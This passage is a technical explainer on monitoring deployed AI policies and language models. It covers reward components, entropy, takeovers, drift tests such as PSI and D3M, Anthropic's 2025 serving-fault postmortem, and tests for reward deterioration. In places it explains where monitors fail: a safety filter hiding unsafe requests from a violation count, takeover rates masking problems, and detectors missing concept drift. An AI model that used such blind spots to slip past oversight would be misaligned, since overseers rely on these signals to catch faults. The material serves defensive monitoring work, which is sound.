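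A value estimate also inherits the flaws of the reward it predicts, and some policies have no value estimate. Sa and colleagues trained their sandwich-making robot to imitate people, so they had to build an estimate separately. When the robot skipped the lettuce after a disturbance, the estimate barely changed because its training labels change by at most 1% every half second. A second output, trained to recognise mistakes, jumped to its maximum.

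### Entropy of the action distribution

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H = −Σ π(a) × log π(a)

A policy that slows down at a crossing half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats there. The entropy is 0.50 if the policy slows down 80% of the time and 0 if it always does. To calculate entropy, the operator must log the probabilities of all actions, not just the chosen one, and some language model providers do not supply them. Entropy is useless for a policy that picks a single action with certainty in every situation, because it is always 0.

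*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, 2020) proposed using entropy to recognise situations unlike those in training, on the assumption that a policy will be less decisive in them. But entropy can also be high for harmless reasons, such as when the shuttle can pass a fallen branch on either side. And it can be low when the policy is wrong, as when a language model confidently states a falsehood.

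On a real robot arm, *SAFE* found little relation between entropy and failure. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. Average entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 on the tasks they used to develop their detectors and 0.46 on other tasks, which is no better than guessing. Taking the highest entropy at each step instead of the average raised these to 0.59 and 0.54. (Detectors that read the model's internal activations did better, at up to 0.87 and 0.64.)

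Entropy may still be useful when combined with other signals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the robot's actions have high entropy and its camera images are unfamiliar. The monitor predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than one that required only one of the two signs.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) explains why entropy alone is not enough. Entropy describes the choices of one trained policy, while the operator wants to know whether the training data covered the situation. One way to find out is to train a second policy on the same data and measure how much the two disagree, but this takes a lot of computation. The researchers instead measured how far the policy's internal representation of a situation lies from those of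 its training examples. This worked about as well as comparing two policies and was up to 50 times faster. They also warn that unfamiliar situations do not always end in failure.

### Counts of constraint violations

Some training methods set limits separately from the reward, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from pedestrians, and count how often the policy breaks them. For an agent that writes code, the limits might forbid opening certain files. These counts are among the easiest measurements to log in production, because the rules are explicit and checking them usually doesn't require waiting for a later outcome.

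The operator should store the underlying signal as well as the count of violations. A shuttle can pass pedestrians at an average of 1.1 metres instead of 2 metres without breaking a one-metre rule, but it is much closer to doing so. Violation counts, like crash counts, should be divided by the distance driven.

A safety filter can hide a policy's unsafe requests from a count of violations. If a speed limiter keeps the shuttle from exceeding 30 km/h, the count will stay at zero even if the policy starts to request 40 km/h on every trip. The operator can detect this change only by logging the requests that the filter blocked. The count also omits harm that no rule covers and violations involving pedestrians that the sensors failed to detect.

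### Takeovers, retries and user feedback

People who use or supervise a system react to its mistakes, and their reactions can substitute for missing labels. One such reaction is a takeover, in which a human supervisor assumes control. Developers use takeovers during training as examples of what the policy should have done. In production, the operator can log when each takeover starts and ends, preferably with a reason.

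Sa and colleagues measured how much takeovers improve mistake detection. Their data included 333 takeovers in 134 runs of the sandwich robot. They trained one detector on hand-labeled mistakes and another on those mistakes plus takeovers. On 24 held-out runs, adding takeovers raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.94. However, they also used takeovers to decide which moments in the test counted as mistakes, so the result shows that the detector agreed with the supervisors, who may have missed some mistakes and stepped in needlessly at other times. The result also comes from a single task.

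Takeovers come after the fault that prompts them, so the researchers assumed that each mistake began 1.5 seconds before the supervisor took control. They excluded the preceding 3.5 seconds from the detector's training because they considered that period ambiguous.

The takeover rate depends on the supervisors as well as the policy. Suppose problems arise on 10 of every 100 shuttle trips and the supervisor catches 80% of them, making 8 takeovers. If problems rise to 16 trips but the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only half, there are still 8 takeovers. A takeover may also prevent a contact that would have carried a 100-point penalty, so human intervention can raise the recorded reward. The operator should report interrupted trips separately.

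Retries are similarly ambiguous. A user who rephrases a question may be unhappy with the first answer or just curious, and a fall in retries may mean that users have given up. A robot's second attempt to grasp an object shows that the first failed, but also that the policy was able to recover.

Ratings depend heavily on who responds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers are dissatisfied. If 20% of the dissatisfied customers and 5% of the satisfied ones leave a rating, the operator receives 20 bad ratings and 45 good ones, so 31% of ratings are bad although only 10% of customers are dissatisfied. If a reminder then doubles the response rate among satisfied customers, the share of bad ratings drops to 18% without any change in the service.

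### When each measurement becomes available

Some training measurements exist only in a simulator. Besides the exact collision damage in CARLA's reward, a simulator can provide the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a van, or replay the same moment with a different action. Developers sometimes give the value estimate such hidden information because it makes training easier and the policy does not need it. That estimate cannot run on a real road, so if the operator wants to monitor value in service, the developers have to train one that uses only what the vehicle's sensors can supply.

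| Measurement | What to record | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward components | Each count, its definition and its weight | At once, except for events found later | Outcomes with no term in the reward |
| Reward-model or judge score | Request, answer, scorer's version and instructions | Once the scorer has run | Errors that the scorer overlooks or rewards |
| KL divergence | Inputs and action probabilities under both policies | At once, if both policies run | Whether a change is good or bad |
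| Value estimate | Inputs and the estimate | At once; its accuracy only after the episode | Flaws in the reward it predicts |
| TD error | Value before and after each step, and the reward | One step later | Errors that cancel between steps |
| Entropy | Probabilities of all actions | At once | Confident mistakes |
| Constraint violations | Underlying signal, blocked requests, distance or time in use | At once | Harm that no rule covers |
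| Takeovers and retries | Start, end and reason | Shortly after the fault | Problems nobody notices |
| User ratings | Rating, and who had the chance to give one | Minutes to weeks later | The experience of those who do not respond |
| Exact damage, hidden objects | Nothing equivalent on a real road | Only in a simulator | Not applicable |

Reporting delays can make recent performance look better than it is. If staff find scrapes on the shuttle only at a weekly inspection, the reward for the last few days will not yet include the contacts that caused them. The operator should record both when an event happened and when someone reported it, and compare periods only after each has had the same amount of time for reports to arrive.

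### Bias from sampling, privacy and missing logs

Running a judge on every conversation is expensive, so operators often score a sample. They may oversample conversations that look suspicious, which helps them find failures but distorts the average. Suppose an automatic filter flags 100 of 1,000 conversations. The operator scores all of those and a random 10% of the remaining 900, and finds 40 failures among the flagged conversations and 9 among the other 90. The raw failure rate is 49 out of 190, or 26%. Since each unflagged conversation in the sample represents ten, the better estimate is (40 + 9 × 10) / 1,000 = 13%. The operator can make this correction only if it logged each conversation's chance of selection.

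Privacy rules can have a similar effect. Users who refuse to let the operator store their conversations may ask about more sensitive matters than other users, so the judge's average score for the other users may not apply to them. Removing names and medical details before scoring can also make a good answer look incomplete. The operator could instead score each conversation immediately and keep only the score, but could not then rescore the conversation with a better judge.

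Logs are also more likely to go missing when something has gone wrong, because a collision or a software crash can interrupt the recording. Suppose 10 of 1,000 shuttle trips include a contact, and the true average reward is 7. If the logs of five of those ten trips are lost, the average over the remaining 995 is 7.5, which hides half of the decline from 8. Comparing the number of trips in the dispatch system with the number of complete logs would show that logs are missing.

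A recording's length can reveal whether the run succeeded. In the simulator that *SAFE* used, successful runs stopped as soon as the robot finished, while failed runs continued to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would have appeared perfect. *SAFE* avoided this by evaluating all runs of a task at the same elapsed time, and an operator who tests a metric on old service logs needs to do the same.

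## Drift, and how to tell a harmful shift from a harmless one

Even with complete logs, an operator has to find out why a metric has moved. Drift is a common explanation, but the word covers several kinds of change, some of them harmless. Faults in software or equipment can also look like drift.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let X be the input to a system and Y the correct answer or outcome. There are two ways to split their joint probability:

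P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which of these terms changes:

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Before Christmas, a bank's customers make more large online purchases, but a purchase of any given kind is as likely to be fraudulent as before.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In an epidemic, more patients have flu, but those who have it show the usual symptoms.
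- **Concept drift:** P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Fraudsters learn to imitate small supermarket payments. The bank processes about as many of these payments as before, but each is more likely to be fraudulent.

Label shift usually changes the inputs too. Suppose 80% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients have a fever. If flu rises from 1% to 5% of patients, the share with a fever rises from 10.7% to 13.5%. The probability that a feverish patient has flu rises from about 7% to 30%, so a model that still estimates 7% is badly wrong.

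An operator without labels can observe only P(X), so *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that they cannot identify concept drift that leaves P(X) unchanged. This is why Solozobov's proxies missed the changes that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. Label shift is easier to detect if the operator can assume that P(X|Y) is constant, because a change in the mix of the model's predictions then indicates a change in the mix of true answers.

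None of these shifts is necessarily harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than covariate shift from label shift. A shift is harmful if it worsens the outcome of interest by more than a stated tolerance, such as the τ in Dolin and colleagues' hypothesis test.

### Other changes that move the same metric

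The average of a logged metric also depends on the policy and on the logging:

average = Σ P(x) × π(a|x) × m(x, a)

The sum is over all situations x and actions a. Here π(a|x) is the probability that the system takes action a in situation x, and m(x, a) is the average value the logger then records.

Covariate shift changes P(x). An updated policy changes π, and so does a serving fault (an error in the software or hardware that runs the policy), even though the fault leaves the policy's parameters the same. A broken logger changes m even if nothing changes on the road. A broken sensor can affect several terms at once if both the policy and the logger rely on it.

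Suppose the shuttle's recorded hard brakes have doubled. Each of these causes could be responsible:

| Cause | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Traffic is heavier | Compare hard brakes in similar traffic |
| Concept drift | Drivers now cut in where they used to give way | Compare what happens after the same action in the same situation |
| Changed policy | A new version brakes more sharply | Run stored inputs through both versions |
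| Serving fault | An overloaded computer delays braking commands | Run stored inputs on the shuttle's computer and on one known to work |
| Broken sensor | A camera reports obstacles that are not there | Compare it with another sensor |
| Broken logger | The software counts each hard brake twice | Compare the count with brake-pressure records |

Running stored inputs through the system again holds the input distribution P(x) fixed, so if the same inputs now lead to different actions, input drift cannot be the cause. A sudden change across the whole fleet just after a software release suggests a new policy or logger, while a change in one vehicle suggests a sensor problem.

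Statistical tests on the inputs do not make these distinctions. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) lists recalibrated sensors, modified data pipelines and changes in the user population among the causes of drift. All of them change the data that the test receives.

### Two-sample tests and the population stability index

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that the current data and the reference data come from the same distribution. In one version, the operator trains a classifier to predict which period an input comes from, then tests it on held-out inputs. If the distribution has not changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. Suppose the test set has 100 inputs from each period, and the classifier labels 120 of the 200 correctly. Random guessing would do that well only about 3 times in 1,000, so the inputs have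 probably changed.

Other versions measure a distance between the two samples. The operator shuffles the inputs between the periods many times and recalculates the distance each time to find out how large a distance chance could produce. Both approaches assume independent observations, but successive rewards within an episode depend on each other, so sequences of rewards need their own tests.

The population stability index (PSI) is simpler, and Ba describes it as the dominant tool in industrial practice. The operator sorts the inputs into categories and compares each category's share in the reference period, p, with its share now, q:

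PSI = Σ (p − q) × log(p / q)

This is the sum of the two KL divergences between the periods, one in each direction, so their order does not matter.

Consider an operator whose shuttles serve several routes. In the reference period, 80% of trips were on easy routes and 20% on hard ones. The mix is now 60% to 40%:

PSI = (0.8 − 0.6) × log(0.8 / 0.6) + (0.2 − 0.4) × log(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.196

The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means significant change that requires action. *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead of 0.25, so operators could classify a PSI of 0.22 differently.

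Ba objects that these thresholds have no statistical justification, since they ignore the number of observations and categories. He builds on a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. With n observations in one period, m in the other and r categories, the quantity

PSI × nm / (n + m)

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. With two categories, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For the change in routes, 20 trips from each period give 1.96, which could easily be chance, while 1,000 trips from each give 98. With 20,000 trips from each period, even a shift from 80/20 to 79/21 gives 6.1, which is statistically significant although the PSI is only 0.0006.

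The PSI also depends on how the inputs are divided into categories. A single category that grows from 0.5% to 5% of inputs adds 0.10 to the PSI, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such category can dominate the index and cause false alarms. If a category is empty in one period, the PSI becomes infinite, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence when some categories are small, because it stays finite. Merging categories also avoids the problem but can hide real changes.

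### Why a significant difference does not show harm

A significant result means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between two samples. With enough data, even very small differences are significant. A large difference may be harmless too, because under covariate shift the error rate changes only if inputs move into or out of the regions where the model makes mistakes. For example, a fraud filter that classifies large online purchases accurately can remain accurate when there are more of them at Christmas.

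Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested detectors on 14 shifts, in data ranging from bank records to tissue images. They counted seven as benign because accuracy had fallen by less than 4.8 percentage points or had risen. One two-sample test, based on a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, had a false-alarm rate of 5% on unshifted data. It detected most or all batches from each harmful shift, but it also raised an alarm on every batch from five of the seven benign ones. In one of those five, which used income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

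The researchers' own detector distinguished the two groups better, but it still raised an alarm on nearly every batch from two benign shifts. They consider some sensitivity to benign shifts unavoidable for a monitor without labels.

### How a change in mix can lower overall success

Suppose the operator with several routes does know which trips succeeded. Success is 95% on easy routes and 70% on hard ones, in both periods:

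- reference period: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%
- now: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%

Overall success has fallen by five points although neither type of route has become worse. The operator can separate the two possible causes of the fall:

- effect of the mix: (0.6 − 0.8) × 95 + (0.4 − 0.2) × 70 = −5 points
- effect of changes within routes: 0.6 × (95 − 95) + 0.4 × (70 − 70) = 0 points

Whether this shift is harmful depends on the outcome of interest. If the operator has promised passengers 88% overall, it is, because more of them now have failed trips. If the question is whether the policy has deteriorated, nothing has gone wrong, and going back to an earlier version would not help. The operator could improve the policy on hard routes or run fewer trips there. (The shift from 80/20 to 79/21, which was significant with 20,000 trips, lowers overall success by only a quarter of a point.)

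The remedy is to calculate the metric separately for each type of route, which is called slicing. Slicing can also expose a decline that the average hides. Suppose success falls by two percentage points on both types, to 93% and 68%, while the share of easy trips rises to 90%. Overall success is then 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 68% = 90.5%, slightly higher than before.

But each slice contains fewer trips, which makes its success rate less certain. The standard error of a success rate s from n trips is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 1,000 trips and 90% success, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.9 percentage points. If 200 of those trips are on hard routes with 70% success, the margin for hard routes is ±6.4 points. To reduce that to ±1.9, the operator would need about 2,300 trips on hard routes, or 11,700 trips in all if hard routes remain 20% of the total.

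Finer slices quickly become impractical. If the operator also divides trips by three kinds of weather and four times of day, there are 24 slices with an average of 42 trips each. At 90% success, the margin for a slice that size is about ±9 points. But coarser slices may hide another change in mix, such as more rain on the hard routes. It therefore seems sensible to choose a few slices in advance, based on differences the operator already knows affect success.

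### How D3M uses disagreement between models

Slicing an outcome requires knowing the outcome. D3M, the algorithm in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoids this by measuring how much several plausible models disagree. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** The researchers train a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class, instead of a single set of scores. The classifier's official prediction uses the average of that distribution. Random draws from it give alternative predictions, which stand for other models that would fit the training data about as well.
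2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of inputs from reference data that the classifier was not trained on and draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions. For each set, they calculate the share of predictions that differ from the official ones, and they record the largest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. **Deploy.** They do the same with a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. D3M raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is above a chosen quantile of the 1,000 reference values, such as the 90th percentile.

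For example, suppose the largest disagreement exceeds 15 predictions in only 10% of reference batches of 50. A new batch of 50 with a largest disagreement of 19 would set off the alarm.

Training data settle the right answer for some inputs but not for others. Where they leave it open, equally good models give different answers, and the deployed model's prediction is more likely to be wrong. Unfamiliar inputs on which the models agree should not trigger an alarm, but a two-sample test may well detect them.

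D3M requires the relation between inputs and correct answers to stay the same, so it cannot detect concept drift. It also requires the original classifier to be accurate. If the classifier is poor, the alternatives may already disagree so much on reference data that a harmful shift does not increase the maximum disagreement. The detection rate then falls to roughly the false-alarm rate, however much data the operator collects.

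The theorems apply to an idealized algorithm that finds the accurate model with the most disagreement. D3M replaces this search with random draws, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these draws fall outside the set of accurate models that the theory covers.

The preprint's argument that disagreement implies deterioration also depends on a condition that appears impossible to meet for any real shift. The argument assumes that the probability of any event differs by at most κ between the two periods, then requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a bound on the models' error. But disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The case for D3M therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

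The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. A model for heart disease was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. An image classifier received newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) that closely resembled its training set (CIFAR-10). A cancer detector received tissue images from a hospital that was not in its training data (Camelyon17). With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, the preprint reports these average detection rates:

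| Inputs per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

So D3M seems to need at least 100 inputs to be reliable on the harder shifts. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the same shifts with 50 inputs. But Detectron needs the original training data and has to train models during monitoring, which D3M avoids.

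These rates may be optimistic for an operator. The researchers repeated the experiment until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unshifted data, and averaged only those. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts being tested, whereas an operator has no samples of future shifts to tune on.

The most realistic test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicted death within 14 days. Between 2018 and 2021 the model's performance hardly declined, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and every method they tried, including D3M, detected the change. This shift was extreme, since the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one.

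An operator who repeats such a test every day will accumulate false alarms. Sequential methods, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), address this problem.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had become worse. The company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025):

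| Fault | Introduced | Requests affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix released on 4 September and complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share published | Change reversed on 2 September |
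| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | Change reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, then for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

The wrong servers were configured for a forthcoming version of the service that accepts much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more short requests to them. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms were less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's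 Vertex AI.

The corrupted output came from a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The fault was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and it affected the step that picks the most probable next words. Anthropic's engineers had rewritten the code for this step to correct a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and in the process removed a December 2024 workaround that had been masking the compiler fault. In some configurations, the most probable word could then disappear from the candidates.

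Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried new versions on small groups of users. The company gives several reasons why these checks missed the problem. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be correct. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, no one immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

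In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and planned better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It asked users to keep reporting bad answers because their reports had helped isolate the faults.

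In its postmortem, the company attributes the decline in its service to infrastructure bugs alone. Because the service seemed to get gradually worse, "model drift" would have been a natural diagnosis, and a correct one in the broad sense of a change in the system's behaviour over time. But retraining Claude on recent requests would have left the bugs in place. A two-sample test on those requests would probably have found nothing relevant, because the bugs took effect after each request came in. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude engineering errors from the scope of their detector.

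Slicing by server could have helped, although the postmortem does not say how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose 95% of answers from the right servers were good, compared with 75% from the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of good answers would fall by only 0.16 percentage points. An operator comparing two periods would need about 150,000 graded answers from each for this drop to reach two standard errors. Comparing the two groups of servers would make the 20-point gap obvious with only about 100 graded answers from each. The routing change of 29 August would then be a mix shift, because more requests went to the worse group of servers but neither group became worse.

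Running the same stored requests on different servers could also reveal a serving fault, but it might have missed the compiler fault. That fault appeared only when the servers processed requests in batches of certain sizes, and it could change or vanish when engineers switched on debugging tools. An evaluation has to run under the same conditions as customers' requests to detect a fault like this.

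## Detecting a fall in the recorded reward of a fixed policy

When a frozen policy's average reward falls, the operator first has to rule out chance. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test that can often do this with fewer episodes than a plain average needs. The test uses the reward recorded at each step of an episode and requires neither a model of the environment nor access to the policy's internals.

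### Why rewards within an episode are not independent

Most standard tests for a fall in an average assume that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution. Rewards within an episode usually meet neither condition. If the shuttle is in heavy traffic now, it will probably still be in traffic a minute later, so low rewards come in runs. Rewards also vary more in the town centre than on the open road, even when the shuttle is working properly.

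Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each from one frozen policy controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional robot that earns reward for running fast. The variance of the reward kept changing throughout the episode, and rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. The correlation between the rewards at two steps depended on when in the episode the steps occurred as well as on the gap between them.

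Ignoring correlation makes a test overconfident. The average of n independent rewards, each with variance v, has a variance of v/n. If every pair of rewards has correlation ρ, the variance is

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 rewards and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times what the test assumes. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would then have a rate of about 31%.

Operators usually treat each episode's total reward as one observation, because totals from separate episodes are closer to independent than rewards within an episode. But they then have to wait for the episode to end, and the total gives the noisiest parts of the episode as much weight as the steadiest.

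### The uniform degradation test

Suppose a fault lowers the expected reward by the same amount, ε, at every step and leaves the variances and correlations as they were. The uniform degradation test looks for this pattern as follows:

1. From the reference episodes, estimate the average reward at each step (the list μ) and the covariance of each pair of steps (the matrix Σ).
2. Invert Σ and add up each row of the result. The row totals are the weights, w = Σ⁻¹1, where 1 is a column of ones.
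3. Multiply each newly recorded reward by the weight for its step and add up the products to get a score, s.
4. Draw the same number of episodes at random from the reference data, with replacement, and calculate their score. Repeat this many times to find out how s varies when nothing has changed. This resampling is called a bootstrap.
5. Raise an alarm if the new score is lower than, say, 95% of the bootstrap scores.

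The weights come from comparing two explanations of the recorded rewards x. If the rewards are jointly normal, the log of their probability density without a fault is a constant minus ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). With the fault, μ − ε1 replaces μ. Subtracting one from the other gives

log p(x | fault) − log p(x | no fault) = −ε × 1ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − ½ε² × 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1

This expression depends on the recorded rewards only through the weighted sum 1ᵀΣ⁻¹x, and a lower sum is stronger evidence of a fault. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm probability detects the fault more often than one that raises an alarm when this sum falls below a threshold. The operator does not have to guess the size of the fault, because the weights do not depend on it.

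For example, divide a shuttle trip into two halves that each earn 4 points on average. The first half is on the open road, where the reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the second is in town, where it has a standard deviation of 3. If the halves are independent, Σ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the weights are 1 and 1/9. Now suppose a fault costs one point in each half:

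| Score | Fall per trip | Standard deviation | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Plain total | 2 | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

If the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would need about 16 trips to have an 80% chance of detecting this fault from the plain total, but only 6 from the weighted sum. The plain total is also worse than the open-road reward alone, because the town half adds more noise than information.

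If the two halves have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because light traffic helps both, the weights become 1.11 for the open road and −0.07 for the town. The negative weight corrects for traffic, because a good result in town suggests that the open-road result was also partly due to light traffic. But with a negative weight, a fault that lowers only the town result would slightly raise the score, so the test would miss it.

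Real rewards are rarely normally distributed. Greenberg and Mannor prove, without assuming normality, that the weighted sum detects a small uniform fall at least as well as the plain mean does, if the test covers enough episodes. The advantage is greatest when the noise is very uneven.

An episode of 1,000 steps has about 500,000 distinct variances and covariances, so estimating the full covariance matrix would take a great deal of data. The researchers therefore averaged HalfCheetah's rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which leaves 40 blocks and 820 values to estimate. The method assumes that all episodes have the same length, so for trips of varying length an operator could divide the route into sections instead. The test could also monitor progress, hard brakes and contacts separately by joining them into one longer signal, though this would make the matrix larger.

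### Falls that affect only part of an episode

Many faults do not lower the reward evenly. If worn brakes lower the shuttle's reward by 3 points in town and not at all on the open road, the plain total falls by 0.95 standard deviations per trip. The weighted sum (with independent halves) falls by only 0.32 standard deviations, because it gives little weight to the town. If the open-road reward also rose by half a point, the weighted sum would increase.

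The partial degradation test is designed for a fall in reward that affects a share p of the steps, without knowing which ones. It subtracts the expected reward at each step, multiplies the differences by Σ⁻¹, and adds up the results for each step across episodes. It then sums the lowest share p of these totals. Greenberg and Mannor set p to 0.9 in their experiments, which discards the highest tenth. They prove that the test is nearly the best possible when the fall is small and the rewards are normally distributed.

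### Controlling false alarms over repeated tests

False alarms accumulate when a monitor repeats its test. In HalfCheetah, the researchers tested 40 times per episode over 50 episodes. Each time, they ran one test on the last 5 episodes to catch large changes quickly and another on the last 50 to catch small ones, for a total of 4,000 tests. Dividing the permitted 5% false alarm rate by 4,000 would be far too strict, because successive tests use mostly the same data and tend to give the same result.

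They use a second bootstrap to set a common limit for all the tests:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference data and join them into a run as long as the one to monitor, with enough earlier episodes for the longest test.
2. Carry out every test the monitor would make during that run. For each, calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a score at least that low when nothing has changed. Keep the smallest.
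3. Repeat this for many simulated runs.
4. Choose the limit that the smallest p-value falls below in only 5% of the runs.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. If an operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per 50 episodes and runs a shuttle that makes 50 trips a day, they should expect a false alarm roughly every 20 days.

The first bootstrap also needs enough samples. With 999 resampled scores, a p-value cannot be lower than 0.001. If more than 5% of the simulated runs reach that minimum, no p-value in service can be low enough to raise an alarm. The operator must then draw more samples or accept more false alarms.

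The procedure assumes that episodes are independent, which is doubtful for a shuttle because rain can affect every trip in a day. Drawing trips one by one would scatter the rainy trips across the simulated runs and make long stretches of low reward rarer than in service, so real rain would cause extra false alarms. Drawing whole days would help but would require a longer reference period.

### Results in three simulated tasks

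Greenberg and Mannor tested the method on HalfCheetah, Pendulum (keeping a pole upright) and Humanoid (walking without falling). They trained one policy for each task, froze it and changed the environment.

| Task | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Episodes monitored | Episodes used in each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 3 or 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5 or 50 |
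| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 3 or 30 |

They repeated each scenario 100 times. When nothing had changed, every test they tried kept false alarms close to the intended 5% per monitored run, even though the rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed.

The new tests detected every increase in control cost (the penalty for using force) and all added noise in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, CUSUM (which accumulates deviations from the average) and Hotelling's test (which looks for a change in any direction) did very poorly in these scenarios. In Pendulum, the plain mean detected nothing even when the control cost had tripled.

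The test's success in the control-cost scenarios is somewhat artificial. A frozen policy does not respond to a higher penalty, so the robot moves exactly as before and only the scoring changes. The recorded reward falls in the way the test assumes, but an operator would get the same alarm if someone edited the reward code.

Changes in the physical environment gave more mixed results. With a longer pole in Pendulum, some rewards fell while the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the uniform test failed. The partial test worked for stronger gravity in HalfCheetah but not for the longer pole, because the variance in Pendulum can differ between steps by a factor of up to 100,000. With a shorter pole, the covariance-based tests raised an alarm although the average reward had increased. The researchers consider this a useful early warning, but an operator who wants to know only whether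 the total reward has fallen would call it a false alarm.

Only a mixed test, which runs the partial test alongside the plain mean, performed well in every scenario, and it was never far behind the best of its components. The paper's main text also includes Hotelling's test in the mixture, but the appendix does not. An operator who does not know what kind of fault to expect should probably start with the mixed test.

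The method needs far fewer reference episodes than these experiments used. In HalfCheetah, 100 episodes were enough to find the largest weights, though some smaller weights were still noisy. With 300, the false-alarm rate was reliable, and 3,000 gave almost the same results as 10,000. The researchers checked this only for single tests, in one task, with two kinds of change. Setting the limits took about 30 minutes per task and test on one processor core, and the operator only has to do it once for each frozen policy.

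### Bipredictability as an alternative to reward

Even an excellent test of the reward misses changes that the reward does not reflect. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, propose monitoring how well a system's observations and actions predict what it observes next. They call their measure bipredictability:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

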